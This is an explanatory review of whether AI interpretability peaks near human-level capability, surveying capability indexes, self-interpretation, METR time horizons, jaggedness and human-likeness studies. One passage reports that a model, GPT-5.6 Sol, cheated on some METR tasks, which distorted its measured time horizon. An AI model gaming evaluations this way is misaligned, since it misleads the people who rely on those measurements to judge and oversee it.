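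Epoch AI named the second component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 at the bottom. Models score high on this component if they are better than their general capability would suggest at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The component was only borderline significant compared with components from random data. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are. But the finding matches Anthropic's focus on coding agents, and Astra and Fable 5.1 show a similar split between mathematics and software.

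Ho and colleagues saw related exceptions in their own index. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, as did Gemini models on a test that uses images. The general score still predicted most results well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Researchers disagree about how many dimensions capability has. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one.

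It isn't clear what general capability is, even if it explains most of the data. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability affects almost everything a model does. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI considers Claudiness a small piece of evidence for the contingent one.

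This matters a lot for Olah's curve. In a deep world, a higher index score would probably reflect a broad change inside the network, which could well affect how clear its concepts are. In a contingent world, the score is closer to an average of the skills that developers chose to work on. Two models could then have the same score but very different concepts, and a researcher studying circuits for writing code would do better with a coding index.

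### When the interpretability score is itself a test

When a model reports on its own internal activity, its answers partly reflect its capability, so plotting them against capability is partly circular. Tests that rely on human judges, such as those Zimmermann and colleagues gave to crowd workers, mostly avoid this problem.

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) tried to separate self-description from general ability in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*. They gave a model prompts of the form "Tell me about [topic]" for nearly 50,000 Wikipedia topics and recorded its internal activity just before it answered. They then subtracted the average over all topics to get a vector, or list of numbers, specific to each topic. Finally, they inserted a topic's vector into a new prompt in place of a word and asked the model what the vector meant.

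Without help, models are very bad at this. Pepper and colleagues therefore trained an adapter, a simple formula that converts the vector into a form the model can use:

f(h) = Wh + b

Here h is the topic's vector, and training sets W and b. The model's own parameters stay fixed, so the researchers are still studying the original network. To score a description, they compared it with reference descriptions of all the topics. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the correct topic was the closest match 82.9% of the time for topics left out of the adapter's training, compared with 0.04% without an adapter.

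Pepper and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. This time a description counted as correct if the right topic was among the 100 closest matches. They compared the results with a baseline named after the party game Taboo. In the baseline, the model was given the topic in plain words and had to describe it without naming it. The scoring was the same, but the model did not have to read a vector.

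Comparing self-interpretation with the Taboo baseline helps test whether it improves faster than knowledge does. If a model's self-interpretation score rose from 60% to 75% while its Taboo score rose from 80% to 100%, the first score would be 75% of the second in both cases, so greater knowledge could explain the whole gain. In the actual experiment, the Taboo score levelled off at an intermediate size while self-interpretation kept improving up to 72 billion parameters. Self-interpretation stayed below the baseline at every size, but the gap shrank. Without an adapter, the models scored below 2% at every size.

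This is good evidence that greater knowledge of the topics doesn't explain the whole improvement. However, the Taboo score may have levelled off because the test was reaching its ceiling, in which case the models' knowledge could have kept growing unnoticed. Some of the improvement may also come from the adapter, which gets bigger with the model because W has d² numbers, where d is the length of the model's internal vectors. An adapter with the same number of trained parameters at every model size would help to test this.

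Self-interpretation rises steadily with parameter count, but the larger models have nearly the same Taboo score. On a graph of self-interpretation against that score, they would form an almost vertical line, as the Claude Sonnet models do when plotted against loss.

Pepper and colleagues also tested adapters on features from sparse autoencoders. For each feature, a language model wrote text to match the adapter's description, and the researchers checked whether the text activated the feature. The best adapter's descriptions succeeded 59.2% of the time for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 69.7% for a 70-billion-parameter one. Existing labels written by other software scored about 50% for both models, so the improvement with the larger model probably isn't just due to better test text, although the two models had different autoencoders and labels.

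These gains are compatible with the falling scores in the earlier OpenAI study, which always used GPT-4 as the explainer. A larger network can be harder for a fixed explainer to understand and also better at explaining itself.

A model that can describe a topic's vector might still be unable to explain its reasoning. Pepper and colleagues tested this in the smaller Llama model with questions such as where the author of *The Republic* was born. The model answered "Athens" without mentioning Plato. The researchers searched descriptions from every layer and position in the text, and found the missing name for 455 of 500 questions with a trained adapter and 282 without one. But among questions where both methods worked, only about 4% of the adapter's descriptions contained the name. The researchers knew which name to look for, and someone who didn't would have to pick it out from many irrelevant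 descriptions.

### Checking the correlation with capability

Ren and colleagues studied a similar problem with safety benchmarks. If safety scores rise whenever models become more capable, a company can present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing". Their test has three steps:

1. Take the models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks and use the first principal component as a general capability score.
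2. Test the same models on a safety benchmark.
3. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores, which depends only on how each set ranks the models.

MT-Bench, a conversation test used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with general capability. Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, had a 62.1% correlation. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have an 81.5% correlation with each other. Ren and colleagues count any correlation below 40% as low, and they conclude that the two alignment benchmarks largely measure capability.

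Researchers could run the same calculation on interpretability scores, and the result wouldn't depend on how an index spaces the models. But a high correlation would be harder to interpret than it is for Ren and colleagues, who treat it as a warning sign because they want safety benchmarks to measure something separate from capability. We would expect a high correlation if interpretability improves with capability, but also if the test simply rewards more capable models.

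A low correlation could also mislead. If interpretability rises to a peak and then falls by about the same amount, as in the right-hand part of Olah's curve, the Spearman correlation over the whole range will be close to zero. Researchers would need to plot the points or calculate the correlation separately on each side of the suspected peak.

A baseline like Taboo can help researchers interpret a high correlation between capability and an interpretability score. They could also calculate how strongly capability correlates with scores on a version of the test that doesn't use the model's internals. If the two correlations are about equal, general ability may be enough to explain both.

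## What does "human-level" mean when a model's skills are uneven?

Parameter count, loss and capability indexes compare models with one another. Olah's curve also compares them with people. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* describes concepts that keep getting clearer until "around human-level performance" and then start to become alien. But for today's models, human level isn't a single point on any axis, because the same model can be years past it or years short of it, depending on which people and tasks someone picks and how they combine the results.

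### People, tasks and conditions

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions of AGI. One popular definition is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues point out that this doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

Whether a model counts as human-level can depend entirely on which people it is compared with. Suppose one adult in 10,000 is a research mathematician, and a model is better at research mathematics than 40% of them and all other adults. The model is worse than the median research mathematician but better than 99.994% of adults.

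Researchers compare models with different groups of people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill, so they compare a model's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

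Comparisons between people and AI systems also depend on the time and tools each is given. Burnell and colleagues want both to work under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools. They point out that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. This is a particular problem for interpretability research, because a search engine makes the whole system more capable without changing the network that researchers are trying to understand.

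Finally, calling a model human-level requires combining its results from different tasks. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median person in all ten of their areas of cognition, such as attention, reasoning and social cognition. This is a much higher standard than average human ability. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities correlate, so the real share is larger, but most people would still fail.

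### Three measures in human units

*Levels of AGI* ranks systems by percentile. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system is at least as good as 50% of skilled adults, an "Expert" system matches 90%, and an "Exceptional" one matches 99%. "Superhuman" systems rank above these. A general system qualifies for a level only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics.

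A model can do "most" tasks well and still have serious weaknesses, and nobody has agreed on the list of tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criticism that the framework treats every system as either narrow or general. They propose five degrees of breadth instead.

Percentiles also stop measuring improvement once a model is better than everyone at a task, so a graph of interpretability against percentile couldn't show the right-hand side of Olah's curve.

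Hendrycks and colleagues score models out of 100%. They divide cognition into ten domains using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an account of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Each domain contributes up to 10 percentage points.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
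| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These are still the latest official scores. As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues listed no newer model on their website.

GPT-5's 57% is an average of ten domain scores, each measured against a well-educated adult. It had full marks in two domains and zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a simple average lets strength in one domain hide a total lack of ability in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 an overall score of zero.

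The total also depends on which abilities count. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. If all 16 counted equally and GPT-5 scored zero on those six, its total would fall from 57% to about 36%.

The list of domains is hard to manipulate because nobody can quietly narrow it after seeing how a model performs, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts this as a strength of the approach. But the score, like a percentile, has a maximum and can't measure improvement beyond it. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proved a famous theorem would score no higher there.

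METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has no such ceiling in principle. METR pays people to attempt a set of tasks, most of them in software. According to *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, it takes the geometric mean of the successful people's times as the length of each task. If three people finish in two, four and eight hours, the task counts as a four-hour task, even if a fourth person gave up. METR then fits a curve to a model's results:

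P = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(ln h − ln t)))

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula with ln t as the difficulty and ln h as the ability.

The horizon h is measured in human working time, but no value of h corresponds to human level. A model with a 12-hour horizon isn't equivalent to a person who has worked for 12 hours. People also have no obvious horizon of their own, since some can finish projects that take years. Anyone who wants a human-level point has to choose one, such as a working month of about 167 hours.

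METR's original study also tested people and models under different conditions. People had an eight-hour limit, while models had no time limit and failed only by submitting wrong answers.

Time horizon estimates for recent models are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The tests have few very long tasks, and the human times for those are more often estimated than measured. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, which is why METR could give only a minimum for Claude Mythos Preview.

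GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to place because it cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. If human level means a time horizon of one working month, the first two figures are far below it and the third is well above it.

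Even with more tasks, the exact horizon would depend on who took the tests. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that an error as large as the typical spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, that range is 5 to 28 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

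So the trend is more reliable than any point on it. If horizons double every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 moves the date when models reach a threshold by about five months either way. That error is modest for a forecast but large for deciding which of two consecutive models is at the peak of a curve.

Equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

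The three measures compare as follows.

| Measure | People | Human level | Above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI* | Adults with the relevant skill | At least the 50th percentile on most tasks | Higher percentiles, then no further distinctions |
| Ten-domain score | Well-educated adults | 100% | No distinctions |
| Time horizon | People who completed METR's tasks | No defined point | No upper limit, but few long tasks |

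### How uneven are current models?

Models can now solve open mathematical problems, but METR's November 2026 study of tasks relevant to AI research found clear weaknesses in those that call for judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

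One likely reason for this unevenness is reinforcement learning, which is easiest to use where a computer can check the answer. It has driven large gains in mathematics and coding, but it is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm.

Skills can be uneven even within coding. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's automated tests, either for poor code quality or for breaking a project's conventions. A model could therefore be at human level in writing code that works but below human level in writing code that a project would accept.

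Performance can also vary between nearly identical questions. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one prompt correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a similar one. "Jagged" is now the usual term for both this and larger differences between skills. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists other forms, including cases where more reasoning makes a model less accurate. A model's skill at a single task may therefore depend on how long it reasons.

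In Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Google DeepMind researchers propose a way to measure the unevenness itself. For each task, they calculate how far the model is from the human average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ is the average human score and σ is the standard deviation of human scores. They limit z to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores. An index of zero means the model has the same z-score on every task, whether that score is above or below the human average.

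The paper illustrates the method with a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles. On the puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, so its z-score was (41 − 64.2) / 22.8, or −1.02.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

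Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the human average overall but well below it on the puzzles. Its successor scored above average on both and was less uneven. Two tasks are far too few to show that models in general are becoming less uneven, and the researchers present the numbers only as an illustration.

The example also mixes two groups of people. The researchers treat the human mathematics scores as those of experts, but not the human puzzle scores. If Gemini 2.5 Pro were compared with ordinary adults instead, its relative score in mathematics would be much higher and might reach the limit of 3. If it did, the jaggedness index would be 2.01 instead of 1.50, with no change in the model.

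The limit on z-scores can also hide growing unevenness. In an invented example, a model has z-scores of 5 and −1 before the limit is applied, and its successor has 9 and 0. The gap between the two skills grows from 6 to 9. But with a limit of 3, the scores become 3 and −1 for the first model and 3 and 0 for the second, so the index falls from 2 to 1.5. This makes the index less useful for studying Olah's curve, whose most surprising prediction is about models far above human level.

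### One model, many dates

An example shows how much the definition of "human-level" matters. A model scores 140, 90 and 50 on three skills, on a scale where a human expert scores 100, and each score rises by 20 points a year.

| Rule for human level | When the model reaches it |
|---|---|
| Best skill reaches 100 | Two years ago |
| Average reaches 100 | In 4 months |
| Most skills reach 100 | In 6 months |
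| Geometric mean reaches 100 | In about 8 months |
| Worst skill reaches 100 | In 2.5 years |

"Human-level" therefore spans four and a half years. When the average reaches 100, the three skills are at about 147, 97 and 57, so the model still doesn't resemble a human expert.

The ten-domain score would effectively use the strictest rule. It gives no credit for being better than a person, so the 140 would count as 100, and the average can reach 100 only when the worst skill does.

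The dates depend on which person the model is compared with. If the comparison is with a median adult who scores 60 instead of an expert who scores 100, the model's best skill reached human level four years ago and its worst will reach it in six months. Both dates are two years earlier than in the comparison with the expert, so the range is still four and a half years.

Real skills don't all improve at the same rate. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the mathematics score rose from 4 to 10, while the scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't change. If the worst skill in the example gained only 10 points a year, it would take five years to reach 100, and the range would grow to seven years. At 40 points a year, the range would shrink to three and a quarter years. Morris and colleagues expect skills to remain uneven but acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced AI might learn to remove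 its own weaknesses.

### Does a general factor restore a single point?

One reply is that these skills aren't really separate, because a general factor accounts for much of the variation in models' benchmark scores. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory likewise places general intelligence above the broad abilities in its hierarchy of human cognitive abilities. If one underlying ability drives most skills, perhaps researchers could define human level as a single point on a general scale.

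*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) provides some support for this. It estimated eight kinds of ability for several AI systems and found that the systems differed in overall level but had profiles of broadly the same shape. Language and factual memory were among the strongest abilities in most systems, and planning actions was among the weakest.

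But a general factor describes how models differ from one another, not how their skills compare with human skills. The model in the three-skill example had skills of 100, 50 and 10 two years ago, 120, 70 and 30 last year, and 140, 90 and 50 now. Each skill rose by 20 a year, so one number explains all the variation between the three versions. Yet the model reaches expert level in the first skill four and a half years before it does in the third.

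The shared shape makes the problem more manageable because, if it stays fixed, researchers can mark where each skill reaches human level on one general scale and use that scale as the horizontal axis. In the example, the best skill reaches 100 when the average is 53, the middle one when the average is 103, and the worst when it is 143.

But the shape isn't entirely fixed. Mathematics was one of the weaker areas for leading models in 2023 and is now one of the strongest. Companies also emphasize different skills, as the split between Astra and Fable 5.1 suggests. The marks would therefore have to move over time and might differ between companies.

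A better version of the reply drops the comparison with human skills. Perhaps one underlying ability changes a network's concepts in every domain at once, as it might in Epoch AI's "deep" world. Interpretability could then peak at one value of general capability even if the model's skills were uneven, but researchers would have to find that value by measuring interpretability, and it might have little to do with human performance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts Chollet's argument that, with enough training data, a model can gain a skill without gaining any general ability to reason. If many skills develop that way, there is less reason to expect concepts in different domains to change together.

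### What the curve could claim instead

Olah's explanation depends on whether concepts are alien to the people inspecting the model, which suggests comparing the model with the best experts who could help interpret it in a given domain, rather than with the median adult. A concept in a medical model might be alien to an interpretability researcher but familiar to a radiologist.

Skill alone can't show whether a model's concepts are human. *Levels of AGI* deliberately measures what a system can do, not how it does it, as do Burnell and colleagues. A pocket calculator is much better than people at arithmetic, but its methods aren't alien. The claim that concepts become alien once a model is better than experts is a separate hypothesis that needs evidence from inside the network. *Levels of AGI* suggests that progress in interpretability may eventually make it possible to measure how systems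 do things, and that future definitions of AGI might include such measures.

With those limits, the curve could apply to each domain separately. A model's concepts in a domain would get clearer until its skill there matched that of the best experts, then become harder to understand. A model could be past the peak in mathematics and still approaching it in planning. This version is easier to test because nobody has to combine the domains into an overall human level.

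If researchers want one curve for the whole model, its peak should be a band. Suppose that in each domain of the three-skill example, concept clarity is 100 when skill is 100 and falls by one point for every point of skill above or below 100. Averaging clarity across the three domains gives the following results.

| Time | Skills | Clarity in each domain | Average clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 100, 50, 10 | 100, 50, 10 | 53 |
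| Now | 140, 90, 50 | 60, 90, 50 | 67 |
| In 6 months | 150, 100, 60 | 50, 100, 60 | 70 |
| In 2.5 years | 190, 140, 100 | 10, 60, 100 | 57 |

Clarity reaches a sharp peak of 100 in each domain, but the average across domains never rises above 70. Clarity improves in every domain before the band and falls in every domain after it. Inside the band, some domains improve while others get worse, so the average changes only a third as fast as the individual domains. Giving more weight to one domain would also move the peak of the average.

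Current models are probably inside such a band, since they are better than most people at mathematics but weak at some tasks that need judgement. If so, a small overall rise or fall in their interpretability can't confirm or refute Olah's curve without separate results for each domain.

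## Do human-like concepts peak near human skill?

Most of the evidence on this question is about how closely models resemble people, which is only a proxy for how interpretable they are. A pocket calculator is easy to explain even though it is unlike a person, and Filan pointed out that the human brain is still hard to interpret.

Similarity to human concepts is still a useful stand-in for interpretability because Olah attributed the decline after the peak to concepts becoming alien to people. If that similarity doesn't peak near human skill, his explanation is probably wrong, even if interpretability peaks there for another reason. A model can be above human skill in one domain and below it in another, so the prediction is best tested one domain at a time.

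### Image classifiers and human vision

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) tested whether more accurate image classifiers rely on the same parts of a picture as people do. It plotted results for 84 networks against their accuracy on ImageNet. The human data came from a game in which players marked the parts of a picture that would help a partner recognize the object.

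For each network, the researchers mapped which pixels would change its answer most if altered slightly. They correlated this map with the human one, then divided by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two groups of people. A score of 100% therefore means that the network's map matches the human map as closely as the two groups' maps match each other.

The DenseNet121 network had the highest agreement, 38%. Agreement fell among more accurate networks. ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy, 85.8%, but its agreement was only 22%, the same as BagNet33, which had 63% accuracy. Even 38% isn't very human-like. Only half of the networks did better than a single map, averaged over many pictures, that mostly marked the centre.

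A second experiment tested how people and networks use the important features. The researchers hid part of each picture and gave 199 people 550 milliseconds to decide whether it showed an animal. They then compared how quickly people's and networks' accuracy improved as more features became visible. Likeness again declined among the most accurate networks, but the peak moved to BagNet33, a much weaker network, when the researchers changed their measure of likeness and kept the same horizontal axis.

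Brain recordings show a similar decline. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) used recordings from a part of the monkey brain that helps recognize objects. The researchers fitted a formula to predict the neurons' activity from the activity of a network's units, then tested it on new pictures. In earlier work, the accuracy of these predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the network's accuracy at recognizing objects, though the relationship was weaker for the best networks of the time. Across 135 newer and older networks, the predictions got worse as ImageNet accuracy improved. The researchers saw the same decline in public data on 104 networks.

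Their own recordings came from just two monkeys, each shown 14 pictures, and from brain areas chosen for their response to faces. The public data make the decline more convincing because they came from three other sets of recordings. The group still defended its conclusion two years later, in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025).

Neither study measured where human accuracy falls on its axis. Fel and colleagues write that recent networks rival people on ImageNet and probably outperform them, which would put human skill near the right-hand end of the axis. If so, likeness to people started to fall well before networks reached human skill, which is earlier than Olah's curve predicts.

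Fel and colleagues also consider whether the decline occurs because the newest networks are superhuman. They think it at least as likely that these networks exploit shortcuts in ImageNet, such as a background that usually appears with a certain object. Some of ImageNet's labels are also wrong, so a network can gain accuracy by learning the dataset's quirks rather than by recognizing objects better. If so, accuracy at the high end of the axis doesn't measure skill alone.

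Networks can become more accurate without becoming less human-like. Fel and colleagues trained four networks to match the human maps as well as to classify pictures. For one vision transformer, agreement with the maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and accuracy improved by 4%. Training rewarded this agreement, so it is more informative that the retrained networks also became more human-like in the animal experiment, which training didn't reward. Linsley and colleagues retrained six networks in the same way, and these predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons better than any other network they tested. The decline therefore seems to come from how developers usually train classifiers, not from high accuracy itself.

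### Language models and reading times

People usually read an unexpected word more slowly than a predictable one. A word's surprisal, which is a language model's loss on that word, measures how unexpected the word is for the model. To test how human-like a model's expectations are, researchers predict reading times from simple facts such as word length, then add the model's surprisal. The amount the predictions improve is the model's fit to reading times. This fit and the model's skill are both calculated from the same probabilities, but skill is measured by average surprisal, while fit depends on which words have high surprisal.

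*On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models for Human Real-Time Comprehension Behavior* tested over two dozen small models of several designs and found that better prediction went with a better fit to human reading times. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) found the opposite in 17 larger models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. Within each family, the smallest model had the best fit, and the fit got steadily worse as perplexity improved. The pattern held for 181 people reading stories and for 10 people reading newspaper editorials.

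The larger models predicted reading times worst for nouns and adjectives, especially names. After "Elvis", a large model is nearly certain that "Presley" comes next, so its surprisal is close to zero, but people still take time to read the name. Large models have seen far more text than anyone could read, and they can predict many such words better than people can.

In a follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh and Schuler (2023) looked for the point in training at which surprisal starts to fit reading times less well. They tested eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at many stages of training. All eight were trained on the same text in the same order. For most of them, the fit peaked after about 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through training, and then declined.

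The conclusion depends on the capability measure. Parameter count had no clear relationship with fit after 2 billion training tokens, but after the full 300 billion, every larger model had a worse fit than the one below it. When Oh and Schuler plotted fit against log-perplexity instead, models of all sizes lay on one continuous curve. Pretraining loss is the best of these measures for locating the peak, at least among models that share a tokenizer and training data.

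Oh and Schuler also trained eight smaller models, the largest of which matched the smallest Pythia model in size. By the end of their shorter training, a model with two layers and three attention heads per layer had the best fit, and both smaller and larger models did worse. The turning point is therefore at a very low level of capability by current standards.

### Where is human skill on the reading axis?

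*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) measured how well people do the task that language models learn in pretraining. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses at the next token in passages from the web. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored 26% to 32%.

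Perplexity is harder to measure in people, because nobody can give probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. The researchers instead showed 54 people two candidates at a time and asked how likely each was to be the real next token. From these answers they estimated that people have a worse perplexity than GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters. The exact human value is uncertain because participants could choose from only 11 probabilities, some found the scoring confusing, and people are often bad at expressing confidence as a number. Unfamiliar tokens may also have hurt people's results in the guessing game, because the gap between people and models shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

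GPT-2 Small was one of the weakest of the 17 models in Oh and Schuler's first study, so all 17 were probably already better than people at predicting text. According to Olah's curve, likeness should decline in that range. The turning point in the follow-up and the human level are both below a fully trained GPT-2 Small. They could be close together, but we can't tell how close because the studies used different texts and mostly different models.

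| Likeness to people | Most human-like model | Human skill on the same axis |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of a picture matter | DenseNet121 | Probably near the most accurate networks |
| Recognizing partly hidden animals | BagNet33 | Probably near the most accurate networks |
| English reading times | A two-layer model, or larger ones after about 2 billion tokens | Below GPT-2 Small |

So the peak comes before human skill in vision and may be near it in reading. Even the reading result supports Olah's curve only if human level means human skill at predicting the next token. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that people write more coherent text than GPT-2 does. Writing coherently takes only one sensible continuation, while predicting well requires weighing all the plausible ones. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that language models may predict better than people because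 they store more general knowledge, and could still be poor at planning. If the axis measured writing or planning ability, human level would be much further to the right, and the reading peak would come long before it.

### What causes the reading peak?

Word frequency is one explanation for the peak, which may have little to do with human skill. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data* (2024) found that the decline with size is strongest for the rarest words. Models learn to predict these words late in training, and larger models learn to predict them more accurately.

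In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) argue for a simpler explanation, that reading times mostly reflect how often short sequences of words occur. Language models learn such patterns early, before more complex ones. In the Pythia models, the fit to reading times peaked at about the point in training when the models' predictions most resembled statistics on pairs and triples of words. The fit and this resemblance rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.97 in one set of readers and 0.99 in another for the time readers spend on a word before first leaving it.

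The timing of eye movements makes this plausible. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, but the brain response linked to activating its meaning comes 300 to 500 milliseconds after they first see it. So their eyes often have to move on before they have fully worked out what the preceding text means.

If Michaelov and Levy are right, the most human-like model on this measure is the one that behaves most like a table of word pairs. Such a table is easy to understand but has no concepts in Olah's sense, so the reading peak would be weak evidence of how clear a model's concepts are.

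The trend can also depend on which layer of a model researchers measure. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, tested 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters. They used each model's final prediction and also calculated what it would predict if processing stopped at each earlier layer. Larger models often had a worse fit at the final layer, as before, but when each model's best layer was used, larger models were on average at least as human-like as smaller ones.

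Larger models have more layers, which makes it easier to find a good one by chance. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because in many of the comparisons around 80% of a large model's inner layers beat the best final-layer score in its family. However, in one task, where people choose the next word from two options, larger models did worse even with the best layer. The decline with size also remained in several of the 13 languages tested.

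Kuribayashi and colleagues' result matters more for interpretability than the final-layer result, because interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. A large model's earlier layers could resemble human reading, and its later layers could then improve on it. But early layers also resemble word-pair statistics more than later layers do, so the result fits Michaelov and Levy's explanation too. On other measures, final predictions still tend to become less human-like as models grow. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports the same decline for brain scans.

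The strongest challenge to a general peak comes from a study of Chinese reading. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five models on the same 30 billion tokens and tested each at 40 stages of training. The table shows how much each model, late in training, improved predictions of total reading time. Higher numbers are better, but they are comparable only within a row.

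| Text | 14M parameters | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

The same five models show a steady rise on the novel, a peak in the middle on the news reports and a sharp fall at the largest sizes on the encyclopedia passages. Human skill at predicting text may vary somewhat between kinds of text, but Zhu and colleagues could not establish why the trends differ. Genre is a possible reason, but with only one novel they couldn't separate its effect from everything else about that text and its readers.

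Word statistics don't fully explain the difference either. For the largest model, resemblance to three-word statistics fell by the same amount on the novel and the news reports, but the fit to total reading time dropped from its peak by only 3% on the novel, compared with 24% on the news. So a peak on one set of texts, like the ones in the English studies, doesn't establish that human likeness peaks in general.

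### Do better models converge on the same concepts?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) implies that better models shouldn't become alien at all. It argues that neural networks are representing the world in increasingly similar ways and converging on a shared statistical model of reality. As evidence, it shows that the larger vision models and language models are, the more closely they match in which things they represent as similar.

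If human concepts also reflect that reality, models should keep becoming more like people as they become more capable, even past human skill. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes this testable by predicting that whatever pushes models towards the shared representation should also make them match brain recordings better. Linsley and colleagues' results count against this prediction for image classifiers.

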